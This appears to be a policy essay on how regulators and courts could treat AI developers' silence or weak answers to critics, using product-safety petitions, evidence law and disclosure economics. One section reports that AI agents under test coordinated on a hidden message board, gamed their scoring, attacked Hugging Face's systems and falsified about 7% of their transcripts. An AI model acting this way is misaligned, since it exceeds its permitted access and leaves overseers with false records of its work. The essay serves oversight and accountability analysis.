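Some regulators have to answer outsiders who haven't proved their claims. Anyone can petition NHTSA to investigate a possible vehicle defect. The petition must state the facts behind the request, and the agency is supposed to grant or deny it within 120 days. It should grant the petition if there is a reasonable possibility that an investigation would end in a recall order. If it denies the petition, it must publish its reasons.

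The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, petitioned NHTSA in October 2009 over the fuel tanks of older Jeep Grand Cherokees, which sat behind the rear axle and could catch fire in a rear-end crash. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2010, well after its deadline for answering the petition, and Chrysler agreed in 2013 to recall about 1.6 million Jeeps. In 2019, another petitioner claimed that Teslas were accelerating without warning. NHTSA took more than a year to deny that petition, and concluded that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal.

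The petitioner in the Tesla case got a reasoned answer based on crash data he couldn't have obtained himself. But he couldn't make a court review that answer, because a federal appeals court held in 1988 that judges can't review NHTSA's refusal to open such an investigation.

The FDA accepts citizen petitions about drugs and normally has 180 days to respond, though it can meet that deadline by replying that it needs more time. In 2019 Valisure, an online pharmacy that tests medicines, petitioned the agency after finding very high levels of a probable carcinogen in the heartburn drug ranitidine, often sold as Zantac. The FDA objected that Valisure's test heated the tablets enough to create the chemical. Valisure's evidence was flawed, but it was good enough to justify a better test. The FDA's further tests found that the chemical could also build up in storage, and in April 2020 the agency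 asked companies to withdraw the drug.

The FDA denied 92% of the petitions filed between 2011 and 2015 that could delay the approval of a generic drug (Carrier and Minniti, 2016). Brand-name drug companies, which profit from such delays, filed nearly all of them, so we can infer little from this figure about how the FDA treats petitions from patients or researchers. Comparable figures for NHTSA are hard to find.

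AI law has no close equivalent. The American state agencies can ignore incident reports from the public. Under the EU's AI Act, a panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model, and companies that build on a model can complain about its developer. Neither procedure sets a deadline for an answer.

### The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI

The Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies, needed only published documents to make a prominent early accusation under California's SB 53. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first OpenAI model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks but was taking precautions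 anyway, including automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced features.

Five days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by departing from that framework. The group argued that a "high" rating also required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deception. OpenAI said the framework required them only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't. A spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". California's Attorney General has not published a finding.

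This accusation should meet any reasonable threshold, because the Midas Project identified a written promise and a release that seemed to break it. Anyone can read the framework and judge which interpretation is better. But judging whether the model could work autonomously depends partly on OpenAI's internal tests, which the group had no power to demand. Under a procedure like NHTSA's, the state would have had to decide within four months whether to investigate, and to publish its reasons if it refused.

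### What investigators learned inside OpenAI

Outsiders can miss a great deal even when an incident is public knowledge. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face could examine its own servers but couldn't learn from them why the agents had attacked. To find out, OpenAI let three researchers work in its offices for six days, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

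They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' secret message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. OpenAI had been testing whether the agents could exploit software vulnerabilities, but had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents found the board and soon worked out how to generate the required answers without doing the work, but they wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check their methods. About 700 of them then joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

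Cotra told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that the agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test kept coordinating even after they had found the answers. Hiding the answers better therefore wouldn't have removed their motive, though someone who knew only about the break-in might reasonably have guessed that they wanted to steal the answers. The researchers also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, making it look as if they had run different commands.

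OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and excluded earlier incidents in training, a later break-in to its own systems, and its plans for preventing another attack. It had planned a two-day visit but invited the researchers back twice, partly to fill gaps they had noticed in the data. The researchers took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

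OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't already public. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased others. They said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admitted that while drafting the report they had considered whether treating OpenAI harshly might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but they stood by their findings.

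Nobody had to meet an evidence threshold to start this investigation, but nobody could have forced OpenAI to allow it either. METR has since documented 44 incidents in which AI agents defied users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder. It wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The National Transportation Safety Board already works somewhat like this for American plane crashes. It investigates once a crash has happened, without waiting for anyone to show that the manufacturer was at fault, and it can subpoena evidence. A similar rule for AI would give investigators access after known incidents, but not after those that a company never reports.

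### Groundless accusations

Developers can reasonably require some evidence before they investigate, because checking even a false accusation costs money. The more expensive the check a critic asks for, the more evidence she should need. Suppose searching the logs for her 40 conversations and similar ones would cost $20,000, and finding a real fault would prevent $10 million of harm. The search is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 0.2%, but a $2 million outside audit would need a chance above 20%. A few genuine transcripts might justify the search, and its results might then justify the audit.

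However, people will make more accusations if they need little evidence, and the additional ones will probably be worse. If 5,000 people each demanded a $20,000 search and only one had found a real fault, the developer would spend $100 million to prevent $10 million of harm. The rules could require critics to provide the full conversation, its date and the steps for reproducing it. This would take an honest critic little effort and let the developer reject many bad complaints within minutes.

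Competitors can also abuse the process. In 2017 the Federal Trade Commission accused the drug company ViroPharma of making 43 submissions to the FDA and bringing three lawsuits to delay cheaper versions of its antibiotic. The courts dismissed the case because the alleged conduct had ended years earlier, without deciding whether it was abusive. The man who petitioned NHTSA about Tesla was betting that the company's share price would fall, and researchers at Amazon, which sells its own AI models, bypassed Fable 5's filters. A financial interest is a good reason to check someone's evidence more carefully, but not to ignore a result that other people can reproduce.

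Developers can put pressure on critics too. During its legal dispute with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed two advocacy groups, the Midas Project and Encode. The Decoder reports that OpenAI appeared to suspect its large competitors of backing such groups. Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, said the subpoena to Encode was meant to uncover conflicts of interest. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said OpenAI had demanded all of its communications with journalists. Undisclosed funding from a rival would be worth knowing about, but a small group that expects a large legal bill may decide not to publish a well-founded accusation. A narrower rule could require critics to disclose who paid for their work without making them hand over their correspondence.

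### Answering without publishing everything

Confidentiality often justifies limiting who sees the evidence, but it is a poor reason to withhold it from everyone. A court can issue a protective order that, for example, lets the critic's lawyers and experts read a document but forbids them to share it. The court in *Pickett* ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's code on those terms, and the European disclosure rules allow similar restrictions.

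The disadvantage is that secret evidence can't help the next critic. The New York court that ordered the release of FST's code first kept it under a protective order, then lifted the order in 2017 at the request of the news organisation ProPublica. If everything about the code had stayed secret, Pickett's lawyers could not have used its errors to support their own request.

An outside evaluator can review the evidence in confidence and publish its conclusions, but the public has to trust that the company didn't control them. The company also has to trust the evaluator with its secrets. METR (2026) describes precautions such as training staff to handle probing questions and letting only the researchers on an evaluation see an unreleased model's answers.

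Until recently, Anthropic could veto METR's reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked under those terms in October for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), using only the company's internal report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. But readers would never have seen a vetoed review, so one favourable outcome doesn't show that the veto was harmless.

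The same month, Anthropic announced newer terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six evaluators had set up at Anthropic and that the company couldn't veto what they published. According to Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, Anthropic can still require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

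The first results came on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds. An outside critic could now cite that opinion when demanding an explanation, although she couldn't have reached it herself.

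She would have trouble checking it, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing. The earlier review had no redactions, but it was also based on far less evidence.

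Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop good safety standards while relying on judgements whose basis is hidden. She thinks the science is too immature for an evaluator simply to check a company's claims against an agreed method. This is a strong argument for publishing more, but some of the evidence could help attackers or competitors. Without confidential review, that evidence might realistically get no outside review at all.

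Others doubt that METR is independent enough. Before the new arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies. He suggested that under the standards that apply to accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest. The November review is some evidence against this, since METR published a disagreement with the company. But it doesn't answer his other objection, that METR's access depends on Anthropic's permission. Unlike a bank, which can't tell its government examiners to leave, Anthropic could end METR's access after a report it disliked.

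## What should a developer's failure to answer count for?

A critic with good evidence may still get no useful answer. Suppose the critic with 40 examples of dangerous advice asks the developer how often its model gives such advice. The developer might refuse to say, or it might reply "almost never" without explaining how it knows. It might never have counted, or it might have deleted the relevant conversations.

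All four failures leave her without an answer, but they differ as evidence about the model. A developer that refuses may have a number it doesn't want her to see. One that never counted has no number to hide, though it may have avoided counting on purpose. One that deleted its logs may have been following a routine schedule or trying to destroy evidence. American courts have rules for most of these situations, and the reasoning behind those rules is useful even in disputes that never reach court.

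### What remains of a presumption after an answer

Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs most presumptions in federal civil cases. According to Justia's *Rule 301*, the party facing a presumption must produce evidence to rebut it, but the burden of persuasion stays with the party that already had it.

In the earlier example of a posted letter, the critic proves that she posted a warning to the developer, so the court presumes that it arrived. The developer's mail clerk then testifies that it never came. Legal scholars have long disagreed about what should happen next. Under James Bradley Thayer's "bursting bubble" theory, the presumption disappears as soon as the developer produces evidence that a jury could believe, even if this jury doesn't believe it. Under Edmund Morgan's theory, the developer has to persuade the jury that the letter didn't arrive. If the jurors can't decide,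 the critic loses this point under Thayer's rule and wins it under Morgan's.

Jurors can still use common sense once the presumption no longer applies. They know that most letters arrive, so they may infer that this one did.

The committee that drafted Rule 301 chose Morgan's view because it thought Thayer's made presumptions too "slight and evanescent". The House of Representatives preferred a compromise in which the presumption itself would count as evidence. The Senate objected that this would confuse juries and pointed out that California had repealed a similar rule after it had caused trouble for 93 years. Congress adopted the Senate's version, which courts and commentators generally treat as Thayer's view, according to vLex's *Federal Rule 301*.

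Some states chose differently. North Dakota follows Morgan, according to its courts. In 1959 the Supreme Court applied the state's presumption against suicide to a man who died of a gunshot wound, so his life insurer had to prove that he killed himself. The *Indiana Rules of Evidence* do not shift the burden of persuasion, but they give a presumption "continuing effect" after the other side has answered it.

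A legislature that writes a presumption against AI developers should therefore specify which kind it means. Under Thayer's rule, a developer might remove a presumption of danger with one engineer's testimony that the model had passed relevant tests. Under Morgan's rule, the jury would have to find the engineer convincing.

### Answers that nobody believes

Employment law shows how courts treat a poor explanation. In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), which Open Casebook's *Circumstantial Evidence (Pretext)* reprints, a woman claimed that a state agency had dismissed her because of her sex. Her supervisor's boss testified that the woman and two colleagues hadn't worked well together. An appeals court required the agency to prove that this was the real reason.

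The Supreme Court held that an employer accused of discrimination doesn't have to disprove it. The worker first has to prove some basic facts, for example that she was qualified for a job and that the employer rejected her in circumstances suggesting discrimination. The court then presumes discrimination, and if it believes her evidence and the employer stays silent, she wins. The employer can rebut the presumption by producing evidence of a clear and reasonably specific lawful reason. The worker then has to persuade the court that discrimination was the true cause.

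*St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993) concerned an employer whose explanation turned out to be false. Melvin Hicks, a Black shift commander at a halfway house in Missouri, had a satisfactory record until new managers arrived in 1984. They disciplined him repeatedly, demoted him and then fired him. The employer blamed the number and seriousness of his rule violations. The trial judge didn't believe this, because the managers had ignored similar or worse violations by his colleagues, and one manager had provoked the argument that led to his dismissal. But the judge thought the campaign against Hicks might have been personal, not racial, and ruled for the employer.

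The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the judge could have inferred discrimination from the false explanation but didn't have to. In *Combs v. Plantation Patterns* (OpenJurist), an appeal court later took the view that a worker is entitled to have a jury or judge decide the case if they have proved the basic facts and have evidence that every reason the employer gave was a pretext.

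Justice Souter, dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court, objected that the rule rewards lying. An employer that honestly can't find out why it dismissed someone has no reason to offer, so it loses once the worker has proved the basic facts. If it invents a reason, it can still win even after the lie is exposed. Justice Scalia replied that many procedural rules treat a dishonest answer better than no answer, at least initially, and that the law punishes perjury separately. He also pointed out that a false explanation isn't always a lie, because a company often has to rely on an employee's account.

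Scalia's last point is especially relevant to AI because developers often can't trace why a model gave a particular answer. If the developer blames the critic's examples on a bug it has since fixed, and the same answers appear again the next week, the engineers may simply have guessed wrong. It would be more suspicious if the developer said it had no record of the 40 conversations and an investigator then found them in its logs, since checking the logs is easy.

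### Refused and lost records

A company in a federal lawsuit can't normally withhold evidence just because it is damaging. As EDRM's *Rule 37* sets out, if the company disobeys an order to disclose, the judge can treat the disputed facts as established, stop the company from introducing evidence on them, or decide the whole case against it. The company must usually also pay the costs its refusal caused. An evasive or incomplete answer counts as a failure to answer. If the company thinks a written question is improper, it must object or ask the court for protection rather than ignore the question.

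Under another part of the rule, a company that fails to disclose information when required usually can't use it at trial. A developer therefore couldn't withhold its test results for a year and then surprise the other side with the favourable ones.

The rule for lost electronic records, Rule 37(e), is more lenient. It applies only if the company should have kept the records for a lawsuit but lost them because it failed to take reasonable steps, and nobody can restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm, such as letting both sides present evidence about what happened. But the judge can tell the jury to presume the records were unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them.

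Some courts had previously allowed that presumption when a company was merely careless. The committee that wrote the 2015 rule rejected this because carelessness "does not logically support that inference". A technician who wipes the wrong server might destroy records that would have helped the company. The committee did not change the older practice for evidence that a company still has but doesn't present at trial, so a judge may still let the jury draw a conclusion from the company's failure to present it.

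A developer's duty to keep AI logs generally begins when a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable. If a developer routinely deletes conversations after 30 days and the critic first complains on day 60, the developer has probably done nothing wrong. The duty suggested earlier, to keep the logs of a reportable incident, would prevent some of these losses and make deliberate destruction easier to prove. *Rule 37e the new law of electronic spoliation* explains that a court may infer intent when a company knew of a separate duty to keep records, normally obeyed it, and ignored it this time.

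None of these rules deals well with a company that never collected the data, because it has nothing to hand over or lose. Wagner's proposed presumption against manufacturers that skip basic tests would fill this gap.

### How much silence is worth as evidence

People can learn something from a developer's silence even without a legal rule. The weight of that evidence is the probability that the developer would stay silent if its product were unsafe, divided by the probability that it would stay silent if the product were safe. If the two probabilities are equal, the silence is not evidence of either.

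Suppose 1,000 developers face similar accusations, and 100 of them have unsafe products. Of those 100, 90 don't answer. Of the 900 with safe products, 270 (30%) don't answer either, perhaps because their lawyers have advised against it. That makes 360 silent developers, 90 of whom have unsafe products. A developer's silence therefore raises the probability that its product is unsafe from 10% to 25%, but three-quarters of the silent developers still have safe products.

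Suppose developers can instead answer to an official who protects their secrets, and only 5% of those with safe products, or 45 developers, still refuse. If developers with unsafe products refuse as often as before, 90 of them stay silent. The probability that a silent developer's product is unsafe is then 90 out of 135, or 67%. Silence is now much stronger evidence of danger because this protection removes most of the innocent reasons for it.

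These percentages are invented, and the real ones would be hard to measure for AI developers. The channel might also change what developers with unsafe products do. If half of them sent the official a vague reply and the other half stayed silent, the probability of danger after silence would be 53% instead of 67%. The official would also have many vague replies to investigate.

The accusation also has to be specific enough that a developer with a safe product would normally answer it. Developers ignore vague complaints whether or not they are true, so ignoring one is almost no evidence that it is true. Silence is stronger evidence when the complaint cites 40 dated transcripts that the developer could look up in an afternoon.

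Repeated refusals to answer are weaker evidence of danger than they seem. If 20 critics ask the same question and a lawyer has told the company not to discuss it with anyone, the 20 refusals have a single cause. If one refusal triples the odds of danger, treating all 20 as independent would triple the odds 20 times, which would make almost any developer look guilty.

The same calculation applies to the committee's argument about lost records. A careless company is about as likely to lose a favorable record as a damaging one, so the ratio is close to one. A company that destroys records deliberately is much more likely to choose damaging ones.

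### When it is reasonable to argue from missing evidence

The critic might argue that the model is dangerous because the company hasn't shown that it is safe, while the company might argue that it is safe because nobody has shown that it is dangerous. Logic textbooks often classify both as arguments from ignorance and treat them as fallacies.

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argued in 2007 that the strength of an argument from missing evidence depends on how likely that evidence would have been to turn up. "Ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't" is weak, because it is hard to imagine what such a proof would look like. "This drug isn't toxic because many good studies found no toxic effects" is much stronger, because good studies would probably have found any.

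Suppose 10% of models have a certain fault. A test finds the fault in 80% of the models that have it and wrongly reports it in 5% of those that don't. After a clean result, the probability that a model has the fault falls to 2.3%. If the test found the fault in only 10% of the models that have it, a clean result would lower the probability only to 9.5%. If nobody had tested the model, there would also be "no evidence of a fault", but the probability would still be 10%.

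It also matters whether the search was complete. If a timetable doesn't list a town, a traveller can conclude that the train doesn't stop there, because timetables normally list every stop. California's reports of critical safety incidents are much less complete, so the absence of a report is poor evidence that a model gives safe medical advice.

A critic can reasonably treat a company's silence as evidence of danger only if a company with a safe model would probably have answered. The lack of proof that a model is dangerous is reasonable evidence of safety only if outsiders had enough access to find a problem, so a company that refuses them access weakens its own argument.

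### Why scepticism might force companies to disclose

In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, in theory, sceptical buyers can push companies into revealing almost everything, as long as proof is cheap and companies can't fake it.

Suppose five AI companies have models with safety scores from 1 (the worst) to 5, one company at each score. Each company knows its score and can prove it for free, and buyers know this. If nobody publishes a score, buyers assume each model is average, a 3. The companies with a 4 and a 5 can do better by publishing. Buyers then know the silent companies have a 1, a 2 and a 3, an average of 2, so the company with the 3 publishes too. The remaining average is then 1.5, so the company with the 2 publishes. Only the company with the 1 is left, and buyers can work out its score.

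This process, which economists call unravelling, can stop early if disclosure harms the company. Suppose a company that publishes loses the equivalent of 0.8 points, perhaps because rivals can copy its methods. The company with the 2 would gain only half a point over the average of 1.5, so it stays silent, and buyers can't tell whether a silent company has a 1 or a 2.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, looked at managers who keep quiet even when disclosure wouldn't help their competitors. In Dye's model, investors aren't sure whether the manager has any information to disclose. Suppose there are ten companies, two with each score from 1 to 5, and one company in each pair has never tested its model and so has nothing to publish. If the tested companies with a 1 and a 2 also stay silent, the average among the seven silent companies is about 2.6. Those two companies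 do better by staying silent than by publishing, because investors can't distinguish them from the untested ones.

Outsiders can't tell which AI companies have measured train-test overlap, so a company that withholds its result can pass for one that has none. A law could require each company to declare whether it has run a particular test, even if it doesn't have to publish the result. Outsiders would then know which companies have something to disclose. But some companies might respond by not running the test, so the law would work better if it also required them to run it.

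A company may also be unsure how its audience will react. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes a politician who doesn't know whether voters would prefer a high income, which suggests success, or a low one, which would excuse a low tax bill. An AI developer might similarly hesitate to publish how many dangerous requests it blocked, since a high number could suggest either a good filter or a dangerous product. The post notes that this uncertainty alone isn't enough to stop unravelling, but it could add to a cautious company's other reasons for silence.

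### How people read silence in an experiment

Unravelling also requires an audience that is sceptical enough. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this with 324 people in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. In each of 45 rounds, a computer showed one player, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5, which the sender could report truthfully or withhold. A second player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the receiver guessed higher.

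Everyone knew these rules and that all five numbers were equally likely. According to the theory, every sender with a 2 or higher should have reported it, and receivers should have guessed 1 whenever a sender said nothing. The table compares two groups whose members switched at random between sending and receiving. Only one group learned the true number after each round.

| | No feedback (120 people) | Feedback after each round (90 people) |
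| --- | --- | --- |
| Senders who reported a 1 | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42.6% | 50.2% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 77.9% | 84.8% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Average number behind a silence | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after a silence | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Receivers knew that silence was a bad sign, since they guessed well below 3, but they weren't suspicious enough. Without feedback, a sender with a 2 who said nothing could expect a guess of about 2.3, and so gained by staying silent. Senders seemed to understand this, because their estimates of what receivers would guess were accurate on average. But receivers thought senders had reported only about 28% of the 2s, when they had actually reported 43%.

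Feedback made guesses much more accurate. In the last 15 rounds, the group that got it guessed 1.50 on average after a silence, and the true average was 1.46. In a third group, whose members kept the same role throughout, receivers still made similar mistakes when Jin and colleagues multiplied the payments by ten. Showing people how often senders had reported each number didn't improve their guesses either.

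Chatbot users are much closer to the group without feedback. Someone who trusts a silent company may never find out what it knew, especially if the harm is rare or takes years to appear. Jin and colleagues note that even many restaurants, whose product is simpler, didn't display their hygiene grades until the law required it. Relying on sceptical customers to make AI companies disclose safety data therefore seems unwise.

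But the experiment doesn't show that people are too lenient towards every silent company. Senders always knew the number, could prove it for free and had no innocent reason to hide it. An AI developer may have several innocent reasons for not answering, so a reader who always assumed the worst would often be wrong. Also, most of the players were undergraduates, and journalists or regulators with more experience of evasive companies might do better.

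### Innocent reasons for silence

An innocent reason explains a refusal only if it applies to both the question and the person asking. The critic asked for a failure rate, and the company could object to publishing its logs without having a good reason to withhold that rate. It might also have a good reason to refuse her but not a government inspector.

**Trade secrets.** A rival could learn a lot from a developer's training methods but very little from the fact that the developer's model gives dangerous medical advice once in 200,000 conversations. The developer might reasonably worry that disclosing this rate would lead to questions about how it filters answers. It could still disclose the rate and refuse those questions, or answer them for an evaluator who agrees to keep the details private.

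**Security** is a strong reason not to publish the exact prompts that get past a filter, because attackers could use them the same day, but a poor reason to withhold them from a government testing centre with secure computers, unless the centre has a record of leaks. A summary of how often attacks succeed, without the prompts, would usually reveal much less.

People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, so a developer shouldn't hand users' conversations to anyone who complains. Removing names doesn't always protect them, because a user may mention a rare disease and a small town in the same message. But a count drawn from the conversations contains no personal details, and a neutral expert could check it on the developer's computers.

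Lawyers often tell clients to say nothing because they can't predict how a jury will read an honest answer. That advice makes sense for safe and unsafe developers alike, so public silence is weaker evidence that a developer is unsafe. California is already using OpenAI's published research against the company. Jin and colleagues cite an economic model in which lawsuits lead drug companies to keep quiet about possible health risks and may also discourage them from announcing good news.

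A legislature could reduce this fear by stopping plaintiffs from using a developer's answer to a regulator as an admission, while letting them obtain the underlying records in the usual way. Similarly, American evidence law generally stops an injured person from proving that a product was defective by showing that the company improved it after the accident. But protecting a developer's answers this way might keep a victim from using the clearest statement of what went wrong.

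A developer may leave a complaint unanswered because it receives too many. Suppose it receives 5,000 a month and can investigate 250. If it chooses them at random, it ignores about 95% of both true and false complaints, so its silence about any one of them is no evidence of whether that complaint is true. If it chooses the most serious ones, its silence about a well-documented danger is more suspicious. The developer could also publish one answer to all complaints about the same fault, which would make it harder to blame its silence on the number of complaints.

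A company may also have a policy of never commenting on safety accusations. Jin and colleagues cite research suggesting that a company may withhold even good news, because disclosing it now would make silence harder to explain later. If the company treats every accusation alike, one refusal to comment is almost no evidence against it. But people can reasonably ask why it adopted the policy, since a company with something to hide would also find it convenient. And if it breaks the policy whenever the answer is flattering, its silence on other accusations becomes suspicious.

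### Matching the consequence to the failure

A court or regulator can respond to a developer's failure to answer in many ways short of taking a product off the market. The mildest is to require the developer to explain in writing why it won't answer. This takes an honest developer a few hours, and it helps distinguish a developer with a specific objection, such as patient privacy, from one that is generally unwilling to answer. More serious responses should depend on why the answer is missing.

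| What went wrong | First response | If the problem continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer refuses | A written reason, then confidential disclosure | A presumption against it on the point it won't answer |
| The answer is unconvincing | Specific questions or an independent check | The decision-maker may treat a false answer as evidence of danger |
| Nobody collected the data | A deadline for a feasible test | A presumption, or limits on the product until the developer runs the test |
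| The developer lost the data by accident | A search for copies, or a repeat of the test | Measures that repair the harm to the other side |
| The developer destroyed the data deliberately | A presumption that the data were damaging | A fine, or judgment against the developer |

The presumption should cover only what the missing evidence would have shown. If the developer won't disclose how often its model gives dangerous medical advice, a court might presume that the rate is as high as the critic alleges, but the refusal is little evidence that the model can help someone build a biological weapon.

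Presumptions have an advantage over fines because the penalty for refusing grows with what is at stake. Suppose disclosure would probably lose a company $500 million in lawsuits. A $1 million fine, the maximum under California's SB 53, wouldn't persuade it to disclose. If refusing meant losing on the same point in those lawsuits, the company would have little to gain from it. The new EU product liability directive works this way when a company withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose.

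But a presumption helps only if there is a case to decide. A regulator that wants to know about a danger before anyone gets hurt may have no such case, so it needs fines large enough to matter to the company, like those in the EU's AI Act. It could also charge a smaller amount for each day of delay, so that the company still has a reason to answer after missing the first deadline.

Tests that were never run need a different approach, because punishing a developer for not disclosing a result doesn't produce the result. Before release, the regulator can withhold permission, as the FDA does when a drug company hasn't run adequate tests. After release, it could order the developer to run the test by a certain date. If no known test can answer the question, penalising the developer makes little sense.

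Souter's objection in *Hicks* applies to all these measures. If silence leads to a penalty and a poor answer doesn't, developers will send poor answers, and they can make them long. Regulators could reduce this problem by listing what an answer must contain. For the critic's question, that might be the number of dangerous answers, the number of conversations checked, the model version, the definition of "dangerous" and the grader's name. An official could then treat a 50-page reply without those details as no reply, just as Rule 37 treats an evasive answer.

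Whether to suspend a product should depend on how dangerous it probably is, because a suspension affects users as well as the developer. Suppose a regulator is considering whether to switch off a model's medical advice for a month. If the advice is safe, switching it off would deprive users of $30 million in benefits. If the advice is dangerous, leaving it on would cause a net loss of $70 million. Under the error-cost formula, the regulator should switch it off if the probability that it is dangerous is above 30%.

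In the earlier example, ordinary silence raised that probability to 25%, just short of the 30% needed to justify suspending the feature, while silence after the offer of a confidential channel raised it to 67%. The regulator should therefore offer the channel first and suspend the feature only if the developer still refuses, unless other evidence already puts the probability above that threshold. It could restore the feature once the developer supplies the failure rate and an independent expert confirms that it is low enough.
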